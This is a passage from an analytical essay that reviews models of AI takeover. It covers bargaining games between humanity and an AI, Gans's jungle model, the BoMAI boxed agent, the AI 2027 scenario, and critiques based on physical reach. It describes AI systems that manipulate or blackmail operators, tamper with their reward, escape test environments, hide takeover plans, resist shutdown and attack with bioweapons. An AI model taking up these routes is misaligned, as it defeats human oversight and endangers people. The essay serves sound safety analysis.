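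Whether trade lasts depends mostly on whether humans still have something to sell. MIRI's comparison with horses suggests that they won't. Salib and Goldstein reply with the example of Alice, a lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour and could do her own taxes in half an hour. She still pays $300 to an accountant who takes an hour, because doing them herself would lose her $500 of legal work. Likewise, an AI that was better than people at everything might pay them to maintain its servers if it were short of computer chips, since people don't need chips to live. If it were short of energy, the argument would fail, because people use energy too. The AI would then have a reason to take over the power supply and, in Salib and Goldstein's words, "let humans starve in the dark".

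They also cite evidence from human conflicts. Indian cities with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims have less religious violence today, and in a randomised trial, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for peace. This is good evidence that trade can reduce violence between groups that will keep needing each other, but that continued mutual need is the condition most in doubt for humans and AI.

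### Dividing the pot without a war

Opponents can also negotiate over who gets what. *Will AI and humanity go to war?* (Goldstein, 2025) applies political scientist James Fearon's 1995 model, in which two sides divide a pot of resources either by agreement or by fighting for all of it. War destroys resources, so if both sides agree on who would probably win, some division is better for both than fighting.

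In an invented example, the AI would win a war with probability 0.3, and each side would lose 0.1 of the pot by fighting, whoever won. The AI can expect 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 from war. Humans can expect 0.7 − 0.1 = 0.6, so they would rather let the AI have anything up to 0.4 than fight. Both sides prefer any AI share between 0.2 and 0.4 to war. This is the bargaining range, and its width is the sum of the two losses. In Goldstein's version, war instead destroys a fixed fraction of the pot. If that fraction is 20%, the range is 0.24 to 0.44.

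Even an AI whose goals are completely opposed to ours will prefer a good deal to a destructive war it might lose. So conflicting goals are not enough to explain a war. Something must also stop the two sides from reaching a deal or keeping it.

The two sides might disagree about who would win. Suppose humans still put the AI's chance at 0.3, but the AI puts it at 0.6. The AI now wants at least 0.5, and humans will offer at most 0.4. With these costs, the range disappears whenever the AI's estimate of its own chances exceeds the humans' estimate by more than 0.2.

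The other possibility is a commitment problem. Suppose the AI's chance of winning will soon rise from 0.3 to 0.8. It could then expect 0.7 from a war, so humans who wait will keep at most 0.3. Humans who fight now can expect 0.6. The AI could promise never to demand more than 0.3. If it kept the promise, both sides would do better than by fighting now, with humans getting 0.7 instead of 0.6 and the AI getting 0.3 instead of 0.2. But once it was stronger, it would have a reason to demand more. Humans therefore attack first, and an AI that foresees this may attack before they do.

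While the AI is weak, it could offer humans everything at stake. If the period before the shift accounts for a fraction w of the total, waiting is worth at most w + 0.3(1 − w) to humans. This is at least 0.6 when w is 3/7 (about 43%) or more, so a deal is possible if the shift is distant but not if it is a month away. If a limit on the AI's growth kept its chance of winning at or below 0.5, humans who waited could keep up to 0.6 even after the shift, so they would have no need to attack.

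### Why a deal with an AI might fail

Goldstein expects both problems to be unusually severe between humans and AI. Nobody can tell from a multiple-choice test score how likely an AI is to win a war. No such war has been fought before, biological weapons would be useless against software, and developers can't fully explain how their systems reach decisions.

Most of these points show only that the outcome would be hard to predict. The two sides could still agree on the odds, for example if both put the AI's chance of winning at 50%. Goldstein anticipates this objection and gives three reasons to expect disagreement. AIs and humans may draw different conclusions from the same evidence. People who can't imagine AI as anything but a docile tool will overrate humanity's chances. Both sides also have a reason to bluff, and bluffing is easier when nobody can measure the AI's strength. The bluffing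 argument seems the strongest, because it applies even if both sides reason perfectly.

The case for commitment problems rests on how fast AI improves. Goldstein points out that AI systems get better as developers use more data and computing power, that some abilities appear suddenly, and that AI can help build better AI. States have gone to war over smaller changes. In 1981, for example, Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor to stop Iraq from building nuclear weapons. Goldstein also cites Fearon's argument that rational opponents may still bargain reliably if power shifts continuously, so sudden jumps are the main danger.

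Some deals would themselves shift power. If humans and an AI negotiate over whether the AI has an off switch, the side that concedes becomes weaker. The same is true if they negotiate over the AI's right to improve itself. Compromising doesn't solve the problem, because even a limited right to self-improvement shifts some power.

Humans build the AI and supply its chips, so they have more control over its growth than Sparta had over Athens's. Goldstein's proposals include capping the growth of AI capabilities and measuring those capabilities better. A cap would remove the cause of war in the example above, but only if every developer observed it. That condition is hard to study in a model that treats humanity as one player.

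Goldstein also worries that a war would be hard to limit once it started. Human enemies often hold back at lines that both recognise, such as a coastline or the use of nuclear weapons. The economist Thomas Schelling called such lines "focal points". They work best when each side has something similar to lose, but an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may stand inside human cities. Goldstein suggests creating some symmetry, for instance by giving AI systems a territory such as Antarctica. This argument concerns how destructive a war would be more than whether one would begin.

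War and takeover are different outcomes. In the example, humans who attack early have a 70% chance of winning. If they wait and then accept the AI's terms, there is no war, but the AI controls at least 70% of the pot and humans may never get it back. A model can therefore predict peace even when the outcome is close to a takeover. Estimates of takeover risk based on the bargaining model have to include deals like this as well as wars.

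### Changing the payoffs, the players and the rules

AI currently depends on people to run power stations and replace hardware, and people increasingly depend on AI. This mutual dependence lowers the value of victory. The table below illustrates the effect using invented payoffs for the attack-or-ignore game.

| Change to the original game | Result |
|---|---|
| Humans need the AI, so defeating it is worth only 2,000 to them | Both attack. Humans would prefer peace, but they know that the AI will attack |
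| The AI needs humans, so defeating them is worth only 2,000 to it | Both attack, because humans still gain by striking first |
| Each needs the other, so victory is worth 2,000 to either side | Peace and war are both equilibria. Peace is the better choice for a side that thinks the other is more than 50% likely to hold back |
| War between two attackers is so destructive that each gets −500 | One side attacks and the other gives way, or both choose unpredictably and attack 80% of the time |

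In this game, economic ties can therefore prevent war only if each side depends on the other. The AI's dependence may also be temporary, because it ends if robots learn to maintain data centres. Humans who foresee this face the same choice as before any other power shift.

Adding new moves can make peace look easy or unlikely. Suppose the two sides replace ignoring each other with cooperation under mutual inspection, which gives each side 4,000. Early warning cuts an attacker's gain to 3,500 and leaves the victim with 1,200 instead of 0. Cooperation is now better whatever the other side does, so peace is the only equilibrium. If the AI can fool the inspectors, its gain from attacking goes back to 5,000 and the humans get 0, so peace is no longer stable. Humans would attack if they expected the AI to attack, but an AI that expected to be attacked would do better to cooperate, which gives it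 1,200 instead of 1,000. In the only equilibrium, both sides choose at random, with humans attacking five times in six and the AI one time in three. The result depends on whether inspection works, which we can't learn from the game.

People find it hardest to accept the assumption that humanity acts as one player. Salib and Goldstein themselves observe that a company that shuts down an AI keeps the benefit, while the danger of retaliation falls on everyone. Suppose, using invented numbers, that replacing an AI is worth 10 to the company that owns it and carries a 1% chance of a conflict in which the world loses 2,000. The expected loss of 20 is twice the benefit, so a united humanity would leave the AI running. But if the company would bear only a hundredth of the damage, its expected loss is 0.2, so it replaces the AI. Having many human actors can therefore lead to conflicts that a united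 humanity would avoid. It also makes promises to an AI less credible, because a deal with one government doesn't bind the others.

Salib and Goldstein think treating AI as a single player may be realistic. Copies of one system that share goals and can coordinate would act as one, and the first such system might discourage investment in others. Goldstein adds that AI systems wouldn't need a state of their own to fight, since most wars are civil wars. But he also cites Schelling's example of a man with six bullets who holds off a mob of twenty because the mob can't coordinate. He therefore suggests building AI systems that think in very different ways, which might make it harder for them to act together. Rivalry among AI systems could also give them motives that a lone AI would lack.

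These models also include law, which may not restrain a powerful AI. Salib and Goldstein consider the view, common among scholars of international relations, that powerful parties obey the law only when it suits them. They reply that AI companies, judges and police work under laws, and that a judge won't enforce an AI's contract merely because doing so makes sense in game theory. This is a good argument that the law affects how humans treat AI, but it is less convincing about what would restrain an AI that no longer needed the courts.

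Salib and Goldstein would also deny AI systems some rights that people have, including the rights to improve themselves, to copy themselves without oversight and to keep their activities private. These restrictions would help keep the players and their strength roughly as they are in the model. If nobody could enforce them, the payoffs that made trade attractive might change during trading.

Mossakowski and Grass (2026), in *The Possibility of Artificial Intelligence Becoming a Subject and the Alignment Problem*, question how these games define a solution. One alternative they use is the Berge equilibrium, in which each player does what is best for the other. In the original table, this means both sides ignore each other. But a player who acts this way already cares about its opponent, so the result comes from a different assumption about motives. They also endorse the philosopher Wolfhart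 Totschnig's argument that trying to keep control of an advanced AI could itself cause a war between the two sides.

### Where the strongest take everything

In *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence*, the economist Joshua Gans (2018) uses a "jungle" model with no law or bargaining. People differ in strength, and anyone can take everything a weaker person owns. People lose nothing by using force, and the weak can't join together. Gans adds Bostrom's example of an AI whose goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the AI is stronger than every human and can always use more resources, it takes everything. Gans calls the proof trivial, since the conclusion follows almost directly from the rules of the jungle.

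In another version of the model, the AI starts with no strength and must spend resources to gain it. It keeps getting stronger as long as it can seize more resources from the next person than it spends on the extra strength needed to seize them. If this holds for every person up to the strongest, the AI again takes everything.

Gans then changes the model so that the AI can improve itself only by building specialised AIs, and can gain power only by building one whose goal is power. Once switched on, that successor would be stronger than the paperclip AI and would take its resources too. The paperclip AI would then make no paperclips, so it never switches the successor on. It faces the same problem with its successor that humans face with it. It can still safely build AIs that do research, and it gets its resources by trade, which leaves humans no worse off.

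The paperclip AI could try to give its successor the goal of handing resources back. Gans replies that the successor could never be certain it had enough power, so it would keep gathering more and use up resources that the paperclip AI wanted. But even a small chance of loyalty might be enough reason to build a successor. Suppose the paperclip AI can make 100 paperclips by trading, 10,000 if a loyal successor seizes everything for it, and none if the successor is disloyal. Building a successor then yields more paperclips on average than trading whenever the chance of loyalty is above 1%. Competition would strengthen the incentive, since an AI that expected a rival to build a power-seeking successor might see little reason not to build one too.

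Gans openly states the model's most important assumption, that an AI cannot rewrite itself and still keep its original goal. If it can, it doesn't need a separate successor, and the model again leads to takeover. The model is therefore reassuring only if AI systems find it as hard to control their successors as people find it to control AI.

### An AI too strong to bargain

A much stronger AI might not need to keep any agreement. Goldstein sets such systems aside, comparing their position to that of people stepping on anthills, but the bargaining model still applies to them. Suppose the AI has a 0.99 chance of winning a war that would reduce each side's payoff by 0.01. It can then expect 0.98 from fighting, so humans can keep at most 0.02 of what is at stake. Both sides may prefer that deal to war, yet humans would have lost control of nearly everything.

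Salib and Goldstein agree that rights and trade can't restrain an all-powerful AI, but they argue that an AI would need extraordinary power before it could ignore the cost of war. It would need weapons that were cheap, left the world's resources intact and worked too fast for humans to destroy those resources out of spite. They also mention a possible "dead hand" system that would destroy things the AI values if it took over. If such a system raised the AI's cost of war to 0.3 in the example above, the AI could expect only 0.69 from fighting, and humans might keep up to 0.31. This assumes the AI couldn't disable the system first, and an accident could be disastrous for people too.

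The claim that two sides with conflicting goals will fight by default is therefore the least robust result in these models. It can fail if the sides can bargain, depend on each other, or expect a long future of trade. The commitment problem is harder to avoid because it requires only that one side will soon be much stronger and can't commit now to how it will act then. Adding more governments and companies doesn't remove this problem, but a rule that reliably limited the AI's growth would.

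## What changes when the AI has limited reach into the world

Game-theoretic models of conflict between humanity and an AI assume that the AI has the means to fight. Whether it does depends on its reach, meaning the networks, people, machines and supplies it can affect outside its own computer. An AI's reach can be limited in three ways, and each weakens a different step of the takeover argument.

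If an AI can only print answers on a screen in a locked room, it can plan to gain power but can't carry out the plan unless somebody acts on its behalf. An AI with full internet access may still lack physical means, such as weapons, factories and robots. It might then control a great many computers without being able to overpower people who have armies. An AI with an army might still depend on human labour, electricity and new chips. It could defeat humanity and stop working a few months later, so it would gain little by winning, and any survivors might regain control.

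Limits on an AI's channels and physical means mainly weaken Carlsmith's fifth premise, that power-seeking grows until it disempowers humanity. Dependence on people also weakens the fourth premise, because an AI that expects to break down without people has less reason to seek power over them.

### An AI that only answers questions

The idea of making a powerful AI safe by only letting it talk goes back at least to *Thinking Inside the Box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012). The paper analyses an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. It reviews various ways of controlling one and concludes that an Oracle AI might be safer than an unrestricted AI but could still be dangerous.

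An answer affects the world as soon as somebody follows it. Suppose a hospital asks an oracle for a new drug, and no chemist there can tell why the molecule should work. The hospital can ignore the answer, which makes the oracle useless, or produce the drug, which lets the oracle affect patients. Trials would probably catch a drug that harmed people within weeks, but might miss one that harmed them after ten years. MIRI's *Takeover Not Required* argues that this problem gets worse as systems improve, because people will want a superintelligence mainly for problems too complex for them to solve, which would make the most valuable answers the hardest to check.

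Restricting an AI to answering questions, as an "oracle", does not change its goals. If its goal is to give as many correct answers as possible over the coming decades, it would benefit from more computers, and it has a reason to word its answers so that people provide more. An oracle would be safer if nothing outside its confinement could help it achieve its goal.

### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, designed an agent meant to have this property. They call it BoMAI, for Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence. A myopic agent cares only about reward within a short, fixed period, which here is called an episode. The setup works as follows:

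1. The AI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. The computer has no outside connection, and no information can leave the room while the door is closed.
2. At each step, the AI prints some text on a screen. The operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1.
3. The episode ends after a fixed number of steps. If the operator presses the button to open the door early, the AI gets 0 for every remaining step, and only then does the door open.
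4. When the operator returns and starts a new episode, the door locks again. The AI always chooses its actions to maximise the total reward for the current episode.

Suppose an episode has ten steps and good answers earn 0.8 each, or 8 in total. After three steps, the AI sees that it could talk the operator into leaving and then seize control of a power station. If it does, it keeps the 2.4 it has earned but gets nothing for the other seven steps, which would have earned it 5.6. The plan might let it give itself the maximum reward for a million steps in later episodes, but it doesn't count rewards from those episodes. An agent that added up its rewards over all episodes would give up 5.6 now for a million later.

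The AI could instead wait until the tenth step and then give the operator instructions to follow outside. It would neither lose nor gain by this, because the operator would already have entered every reward it cares about. Cohen and colleagues therefore describe BoMAI as indifferent to power in the outside world. They present it as an exception to instrumental convergence, even though it is a motivated agent that could become better than people at any task.

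The argument fails if we remove either the room or the short horizon. A far-sighted AI in the same room would have a reason to manipulate the operator, because what happened outside could raise its reward in later episodes. A myopic AI with an internet connection might be able, within a single episode, to break into the system that records its reward.

### What the proof assumes

BoMAI has to learn how the room works. In some episodes, a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses its actions. This happens more often when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor's choices. Cohen and colleagues prove that the mentor's involvement falls towards zero and that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would. The proof assumes that the hypotheses BoMAI considers include the true description of the world. One way to guarantee this is to have it consider every hypothesis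 that a computer could simulate, which no real machine could do.

A subtler problem is what the AI believes its reward is. The computer stores the rewards the operator types as numbers in its memory. If nobody has ever tampered with that memory, the AI's experience is equally consistent with its reward being what the operator types or the number the computer stores. An AI that believed its reward was the stored number might trick the operator into starting a process in the outside world that would later change that number.

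Cohen and colleagues deal with this by making the AI favour hypotheses that need little memory to predict what happens during an episode. A hypothesis that needs ℓ units of memory gets a starting weight proportional to

β^ℓ

where β is a number between 0 and 1. To predict rewards that depend only on the room, the AI can treat the outside world as frozen until the door opens. To predict rewards that also depend on outside events, it has to keep track of those events as well, which should take more memory.

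For example, suppose the harmless hypothesis needs 20 units, the dangerous one needs 30, and β is 1/2. The harmless hypothesis starts with 2^10, or 1,024, times as much weight. That ratio stays the same as long as both hypotheses fit the AI's experience equally well. The AI acts only on its most probable hypothesis. Cohen and colleagues prove that, as β approaches 0, the probability that the AI eventually settles on harmless hypotheses for good approaches 1.

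They assume, without proving it, that dangerous hypotheses always need more memory. They offer some evidence from a public leaderboard for AI programs, where the better programs used more memory in larger environments. This makes the assumption more plausible, but these programs were much simpler than an AI with detailed beliefs about its own reward.

The theorem is also only asymptotic, as the title says, so it gives no date by which the AI becomes safe. Cohen and colleagues argue informally that the AI would quickly learn that opening the door ends its reward, long before it knew enough about the outside world to make plans there. This seems reasonable, but an AI that started out knowing a lot about the outside world, as a language model does, wouldn't learn these things in that order.

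Even a harmless BoMAI has a reason to give answers that are convincing rather than correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could handle this through trial and error, for instance by asking the AI in the next episode for the best argument against its own proposal. They take blackmail more seriously, since the AI could threaten damage outside the room unless the operator gave it a high reward. They reply that the operator can defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving the room, but this works only if the operator recognises which actions would carry out the threat.

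The closed-world assumption here favours humanity. Engineers have to identify and block every way information could leave the room, and if they miss one, the theorem doesn't apply to the room they built. The design would also be hard to sell, because an AI that can't leave the room can't run a customer's software or place an order. MIRI recalls that early safety researchers argued over how strictly developers would isolate powerful systems. Developers now routinely let models write and run code, and customers connect the models to whatever tools and databases they have.

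### The takeover in *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known recent takeover story, includes almost no confinement of AI systems. It describes a fictional American company called OpenBrain that builds a series of ever more capable AI systems. In one ending people slow down, and in the other they race ahead and AI takes over.

In the AI 2027 scenario, a company called OpenBrain is running 300,000 copies of a system called Agent-4 by September 2027, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. Agent-4 is misaligned, but it doesn't try to escape from its data centre, because the company will let it design the next system as long as it seems loyal. Agent-4 plans to make that system loyal to itself. The US government, afraid of losing to China, adopts the new AI and uses it to industrialise as fast as possible. By 2030, an AI called Consensus-1 is covering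 prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. After about three months, it finds people too much of an obstacle, kills nearly all of them with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors.

| Step in the story | Reach that it assumes | Where the reach comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-4 designs its successor | Control over how the next AI turns out | OpenBrain, which needs Agent-4's research |
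| The successor spreads through government and business | Influence over officials and the public | A government that wants to win a race, and the AI's skill at persuasion |
| Factories produce robots in huge numbers | Physical means | People who want growth and military strength |
| The robots keep the economy going without people | Independence from human labour | The earlier build-up of robots and factories |
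| The AI attacks everywhere at once | Weapons that nobody detects in time | The AI's own secret preparations |

For most of the story, people extend the AI's reach on purpose. The more relevant objections are therefore that people wouldn't trust the AI with so much, or that the factories and robots would take far longer to build. The objection that an AI couldn't break into a factory matters less.

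In the story, superintelligence arrives in December 2027 and the takeover comes in mid-2030, which leaves about two and a half years for the physical build-up. In November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their median forecasts were somewhat later. Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, reports that in November 2026 Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, expected an AI that could match an AI lab's researchers sometime in 2027. But even if software progress stays on schedule, robotics could fall years behind.

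### Boats, chips and doubling times

*Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* (Kaveh, 2026) focuses on this build-up. Kaveh, a physicist and science-fiction writer, has always assumed that superintelligence is possible, but complains that extinction scenarios spend tens of thousands of words on how an AI becomes misaligned and then two or three vague paragraphs on how it kills everyone. Kaveh thinks their writers treat the physical world as another computer to hack, or as a chessboard on which the smarter player always finds a way. But hauling enough material around the globe to build a machine civilisation takes a long time, and somebody would probably notice the preparations for a worldwide attack.

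geohot (2026), in *AI 2040 and the Cult of Intelligence*, makes a similar case from experience at comma, a company whose product is about as complex as a mobile phone. Suppliers send the wrong part, or a chip warps in the oven. A boat from China takes three weeks and a chip takes three months to make, and neither gets faster because a cleverer mind placed the order.

Planning ahead reduces the effect of these delays. A chip factory that takes three months to make each chip can still ship chips every day, because it works on many at once. The delay is more serious when each design has to wait for tests of the previous one, since two and a half years allows only ten three-month rounds. An AI that made better use of each round would need fewer of them, but it couldn't skip testing altogether unless its simulations were extremely accurate.

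The speed at which robots and factories can multiply matters most. Suppose there are a million useful robots when superintelligence arrives. After two and a half years, there will be about a billion if their number doubles every three months, but fewer than six million if it doubles once a year, which is far too few to replace human labour. The 2030 date in *AI 2027* depends heavily on a doubling time much closer to three months than to a year. Ho (2026), in *The missing half of AI futurism debates*, complains that people arguing about future technologies rarely work out how hard those technologies are to build, although this largely determines when they arrive.

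Historical precedents are mixed. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years to go from initial design to large-scale production, but during the Second World War American carmakers switched to making tanks and aircraft within a couple of years. A government that believed it was in a race would probably move at something closer to the wartime pace.

Kaveh argues against the prospect of extinction in this decade and the foreseeable future, but takeover requires less than extinction. The AI would also need to hide only its plans for the factories, not the factories themselves. Kaveh's point about detection is strongest against the final attack, where the AI needs weapons that nobody wanted it to have.

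### Two million troops and their equipment

Steckler (2026) argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* that armed forces are hard to seize through a computer. Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, sees three ways an AI might gain enough military force to overthrow governments. It could take control of existing weapons, manufacture its own, or persuade or threaten leaders into ordering their forces to stand down.

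The US military has over 2 million troops and roughly 750 bases abroad, in about 80 countries and territories. It operates thousands of combat aircraft, hundreds of warships, thousands of tanks and artillery pieces and millions of small arms. Most of this equipment is guarded, needs a human crew and is not connected to the internet. Steckler's company had about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. Steckler writes that AI agents could have disabled virtually none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid. Today's "AI-enabled" drones mostly have human pilots, and people still have to switch them on or load them onto catapults.

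An AI could take over the arsenal only if the military first replaced much of it with weapons that AI controls. Steckler expects this replacement to be slow. Some US cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made them obsolete, and the nuclear command system used 8-inch floppy disks until 2019.

Steckler admits that an AI might overcome any one of these obstacles, but thinks it unlikely to overcome all of them. This is right if the obstacles are independent. With five obstacles and a 51% chance of getting past each, the chance of getting past all five is about 3%. But an AI clever enough to overcome one obstacle may be clever enough to overcome the rest. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the AI is capable enough to get past each obstacle 95% of the time, and an 80% chance that it is weaker and gets past each one 40% of the time.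 The average chance per obstacle is still 51%, but the chance of getting past all five rises to 16%, which is still unlikely but nearly five times as high as when the obstacles are independent.

Human crews are also a better defence against hacking than against persuasion. A tank with no internet connection still moves when its crew gets an order, and the crew can't easily tell whether an AI talked a general into giving that order. Steckler's figures are therefore stronger evidence against an AI seizing existing weapons by itself than against one working through the chain of command.

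### Would people hand over control?

MIRI responds to such arguments by saying that the AI won't have to seize anything, because people will "hand over the keys, willingly and enthusiastically". Any AI powerful enough to threaten humanity will probably be the best system available, and companies will already have connected it to everything it can improve.

MIRI imagines two investment firms with equally good trading AIs. One has a team that examines every recommendation before acting on it, and the other just follows its AI. Once the AI reliably beats human traders, the firm that doesn't check makes much more money, because it can carry out hundreds or thousands more trades a day. In a business like this, competition steadily removes human oversight. An army may go decades without fighting a serious rival, so nothing forces it to remove its human crews as quickly as a trading firm removes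 its reviewers, although an actual war might.

Taking power back from AI could also be hard. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered switching off the nation's electricity for two minutes as a tribute. Critics objected that this would waste tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, so President Hoover asked people to dim their lights for one minute instead. A 29-hour blackout in 2003 that affected some 50 million people may have caused as many as 90 deaths. MIRI expects AI to become as hard to switch off as electricity was in 1931. A hospital that saves twice as many patients with AI can't remove it without letting people die, and switching AI off would do more harm with each new system that relies on it.

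The Edison story is weak evidence about how people would act in an emergency, as MIRI partly acknowledges, because people will give up more to survive than to honour an inventor. In 2020, governments across much of the world closed schools and businesses within weeks, at enormous expense. But by then people could see that others were dying. If an AI hid its intentions, people would have much less reason to accept such measures.

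Another reply is that an AI could gain physical means from ordinary technology. *Stuxnet not Skynet*, an essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects stories about nanotechnology but argues that straightforward improvements in drones, robots, cyberweapons and bioweapons would be enough for an AI good at strategy. It compares such an AI to the conquistadors, who defeated the Aztecs with better weapons and greater resistance to disease.

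The conquistadors also had tens of thousands of local allies who wanted the Aztecs gone, which may be the more useful part of the comparison. An AI with money or something else to offer could gain reach by hiring people or taking a side in an existing conflict. But its hold on them might be weak. Governments can freeze bank accounts, employees can talk to the police, and a human frontman the AI relies on can change sides. The Spanish could also feed themselves in Mexico, whereas an AI that defeated the people running its power stations might not last long without them.

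### An AI that still needs people

Saklakov's model of confrontation doesn't include the possibility that the AI breaks down after it wins, but it is easy to add. As before, the AI earns 1 per step, has a discount factor of 0.99 and faces a 1% risk of shutdown per step under human control, so cooperating is worth 50.25. Suppose that after a takeover it breaks down for good with probability d in each step, because nobody replaces its chips or repairs its power lines. A takeover that is certain to succeed, with no other penalty, is then worth

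V(takeover) = γ / (1 − γ(1 − d))

If d is 5%, the takeover is worth about 17, much less than cooperating. If d is 1%, it is worth 49.7, still slightly less than cooperating. If d is 0.1%, it is worth about 90, more than cooperating. An AI like this gains by taking over only if its chance of breaking down without people is lower than the chance that people will switch it off.

If an AI depends on an economy run by people, that dependence can prevent a takeover even when the AI could easily win, because it rules out any path that destroys the economy. The AI would have to keep people working for it or replace them first.

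Replacing human workers is harder than building a few robots. An AI might try to start with one robot and a chip attached to a solar panel, but the robot would have to help make more than one complete replacement, including the motors and chips, before it wore out. Chip factories cost billions of dollars and rely on specialised suppliers in many countries. If the AI had to rebuild that supply chain from scrap, its existing hardware might fail before it finished.

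An AI's dependence on people does more to delay a takeover than to remove the motive for one. Suppose the AI expects new robots to cut its risk of breakdown from 5% to 0.1% thirty steps from now. Cooperating until then and taking over afterwards is worth about 72, compared with 50.25 for cooperating indefinitely and 17 for attacking now. The AI therefore has a reason to help people build robots and automated factories. People want these anyway, so a loyal AI would help too, and the help wouldn't reveal a plan to attack.

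### Does limited reach last?

In July 2026, OpenAI agents left a test environment that the company had meant to keep isolated. Outside researchers investigated the incident in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). In October 2026, Anthropic reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites.

These incidents are good evidence that companies can fail to limit an AI's information channels even when they intend to. They suggest that a real "box" may be much leakier than the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem, but they don't refute the theorem, which assumes that the AI is in a sealed room with no network. They provide little direct evidence about physical means or independence, because the agents gained no factories or weapons and still ran on computers that people maintained.

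Cotra (2026), one of the investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Cotra writes that the July incident feels "more than 50% of the way" from the cheating on tasks that researchers knew of six months earlier to a full takeover, based on both what the agents were trying to do and how much they achieved. Since Cotra expects AI to keep improving extremely quickly, the incident might be the last warning before it is too late.

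In Cotra's account, as AI companies hand more work to AI agents, a group of rogue agents could come to control a company's operations and the development of its future systems. By then, governments and militaries might depend entirely on those systems, which would let the agents seize military power. *AI 2027* describes much the same route to takeover.

Steckler quotes this passage and agrees that the incidents deserve serious concern, but doubts that they are early stages of a military takeover. An AI would also have to want one and be able to defeat or deter armies, and people would have to be careless enough to let it. Steckler thinks safety advocates should concentrate on poorly controlled AI in the armed forces, which is already dangerous. Officials who dismiss takeover stories might accept solutions to this problem, many of which would also make a takeover less likely.

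The "50%" is an impression that depends on how one measures the distance. Much of it may have already been covered if the hard part is getting AI systems to work together against their developers' wishes, but nearly all of it remains if the hard part is gaining control of armies and supply chains. Steckler's figures describe today's military, while Cotra is talking about a future one that relies on AI. They therefore disagree mostly about whether the military will come to rely on AI before people react to the warnings.

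Steckler expects slow physical change to give the world time to become more alert to the danger. That depends on people hearing about incidents and acting on them. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points out that agents started breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company didn't disclose the problem until the end of July.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each year's incidents have a 20% chance of leading governments to adopt effective restrictions. If militaries take fifteen years to become dependent on AI, the chance that they do so before such restrictions exist is about 4%. If they take three years, the chance is 51%. But if MIRI is right that political gridlock will block nearly every response, the yearly chance of effective restrictions might be only 2%. Militaries would then have a 74% chance of becoming dependent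 without them, even over fifteen years.

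## What changes when the AI has no reason to compete

An AI could run every factory and army in the world and still leave people in charge if it had nothing to gain by taking over. In Carlsmith's framework, such an AI cooperates even when a takeover is certain to succeed. Removing the motive therefore prevents takeover however powerful the AI is, while outside restraints may fail once it is strong enough.

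A model can remove the AI's motive to compete in several ways. The AI's goals might end with its current task, cover only a short period, or be easy to satisfy. The AI might value human control for its own sake, or be unsure what people want and so prefer to let them decide. Each design makes the AI less useful in some way, which matters because developers compete with each other.

### Goals that end soon or are easy to satisfy

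An AI whose only goal is to translate one letter has no goals for what happens after it finishes, so it has no reason to seize a country. But it still has a small reason to ignore a stop button, because being stopped halfway would prevent it from finishing. *ShutdownMod* (2026) inserts shutdown requests into recorded runs of AI agents, and it lists prioritizing the task as one of the reasons agents give for not complying.

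The protection also depends on the size of the task. "Keep this company profitable" is a single task, but it has no end. People could split it into many small tasks, but somebody would then have to plan how they fit together. If an AI does the planning, that AI has the large goal again.

A short horizon is easier to analyse. Suppose an AI earns 1 a day under human control and cares only about the next H days. Seizing power takes T days, during which it earns nothing, and then multiplies its daily reward by R. Cooperating is worth H and the takeover is worth R × (H − T), so the takeover pays only if

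H > T × R/(R − 1)

If a takeover takes 30 days and doubles the reward, the AI's horizon must be longer than 60 days for the takeover to be worthwhile. If it multiplies the reward by ten, a horizon of more than about 33 days is enough. An AI gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer than its horizon, however large the reward. Cohen and colleagues' boxed myopic agent relies on this fact and uses a sealed room to rule out quicker takeovers.

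The drawback is that an AI with a 30-day horizon won't fix a roof that will start leaking next winter. Discounting causes a milder version of this problem in training. *ProCredit* (2026) describes it as a "length tax" on AI agents, because each extra step delays all later rewards. With a discount factor of 0.95 per step, success 20 steps away counts for 36% of its full value, and success 40 steps away for 13%. According to *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), nearly all training frameworks for language models use no discounting. The models' horizon is still limited, because each training episode ends and nothing that happens afterwards affects its reward.

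Katja Grace (2022) notes in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* that goals can also be too easily satisfied to justify a takeover. Bostrom's AI that takes over the world to be sure of one paperclip still has a slight motive. But if control of the world would only raise its confidence from 99.9% to 99.99%, a one-in-a-thousand risk of losing the paperclip in the attempt would deter it. This AI's extreme caution makes it much safer than an ambitious AI, though it still has some motive to take over.

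Designers could tell the AI to accept any plan with at least a 99% chance of success. It would then have no reason to prefer a takeover, but the rule wouldn't exclude one either. Goals that need constant upkeep are harder to satisfy. Grace describes a range of systems that keep a room at 68 degrees, from an ordinary thermostat to one that buys research and builds a mining empire to hold the temperature steady. This kind of AI would also be hard to sell, because a company that wants as much profit as possible has little use for a system that settles for a good enough result.

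### Goals that include human control

As in Saklakov's model, an AI stays loyal if it dislikes ending human control strongly enough. But it is hard to specify what human control is. Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, points out that an AI is resisting shutdown if it manipulates its user to avoid being shut down, but not if it avoids shutdown by doing good work. The difference depends on what people want, which is complicated.

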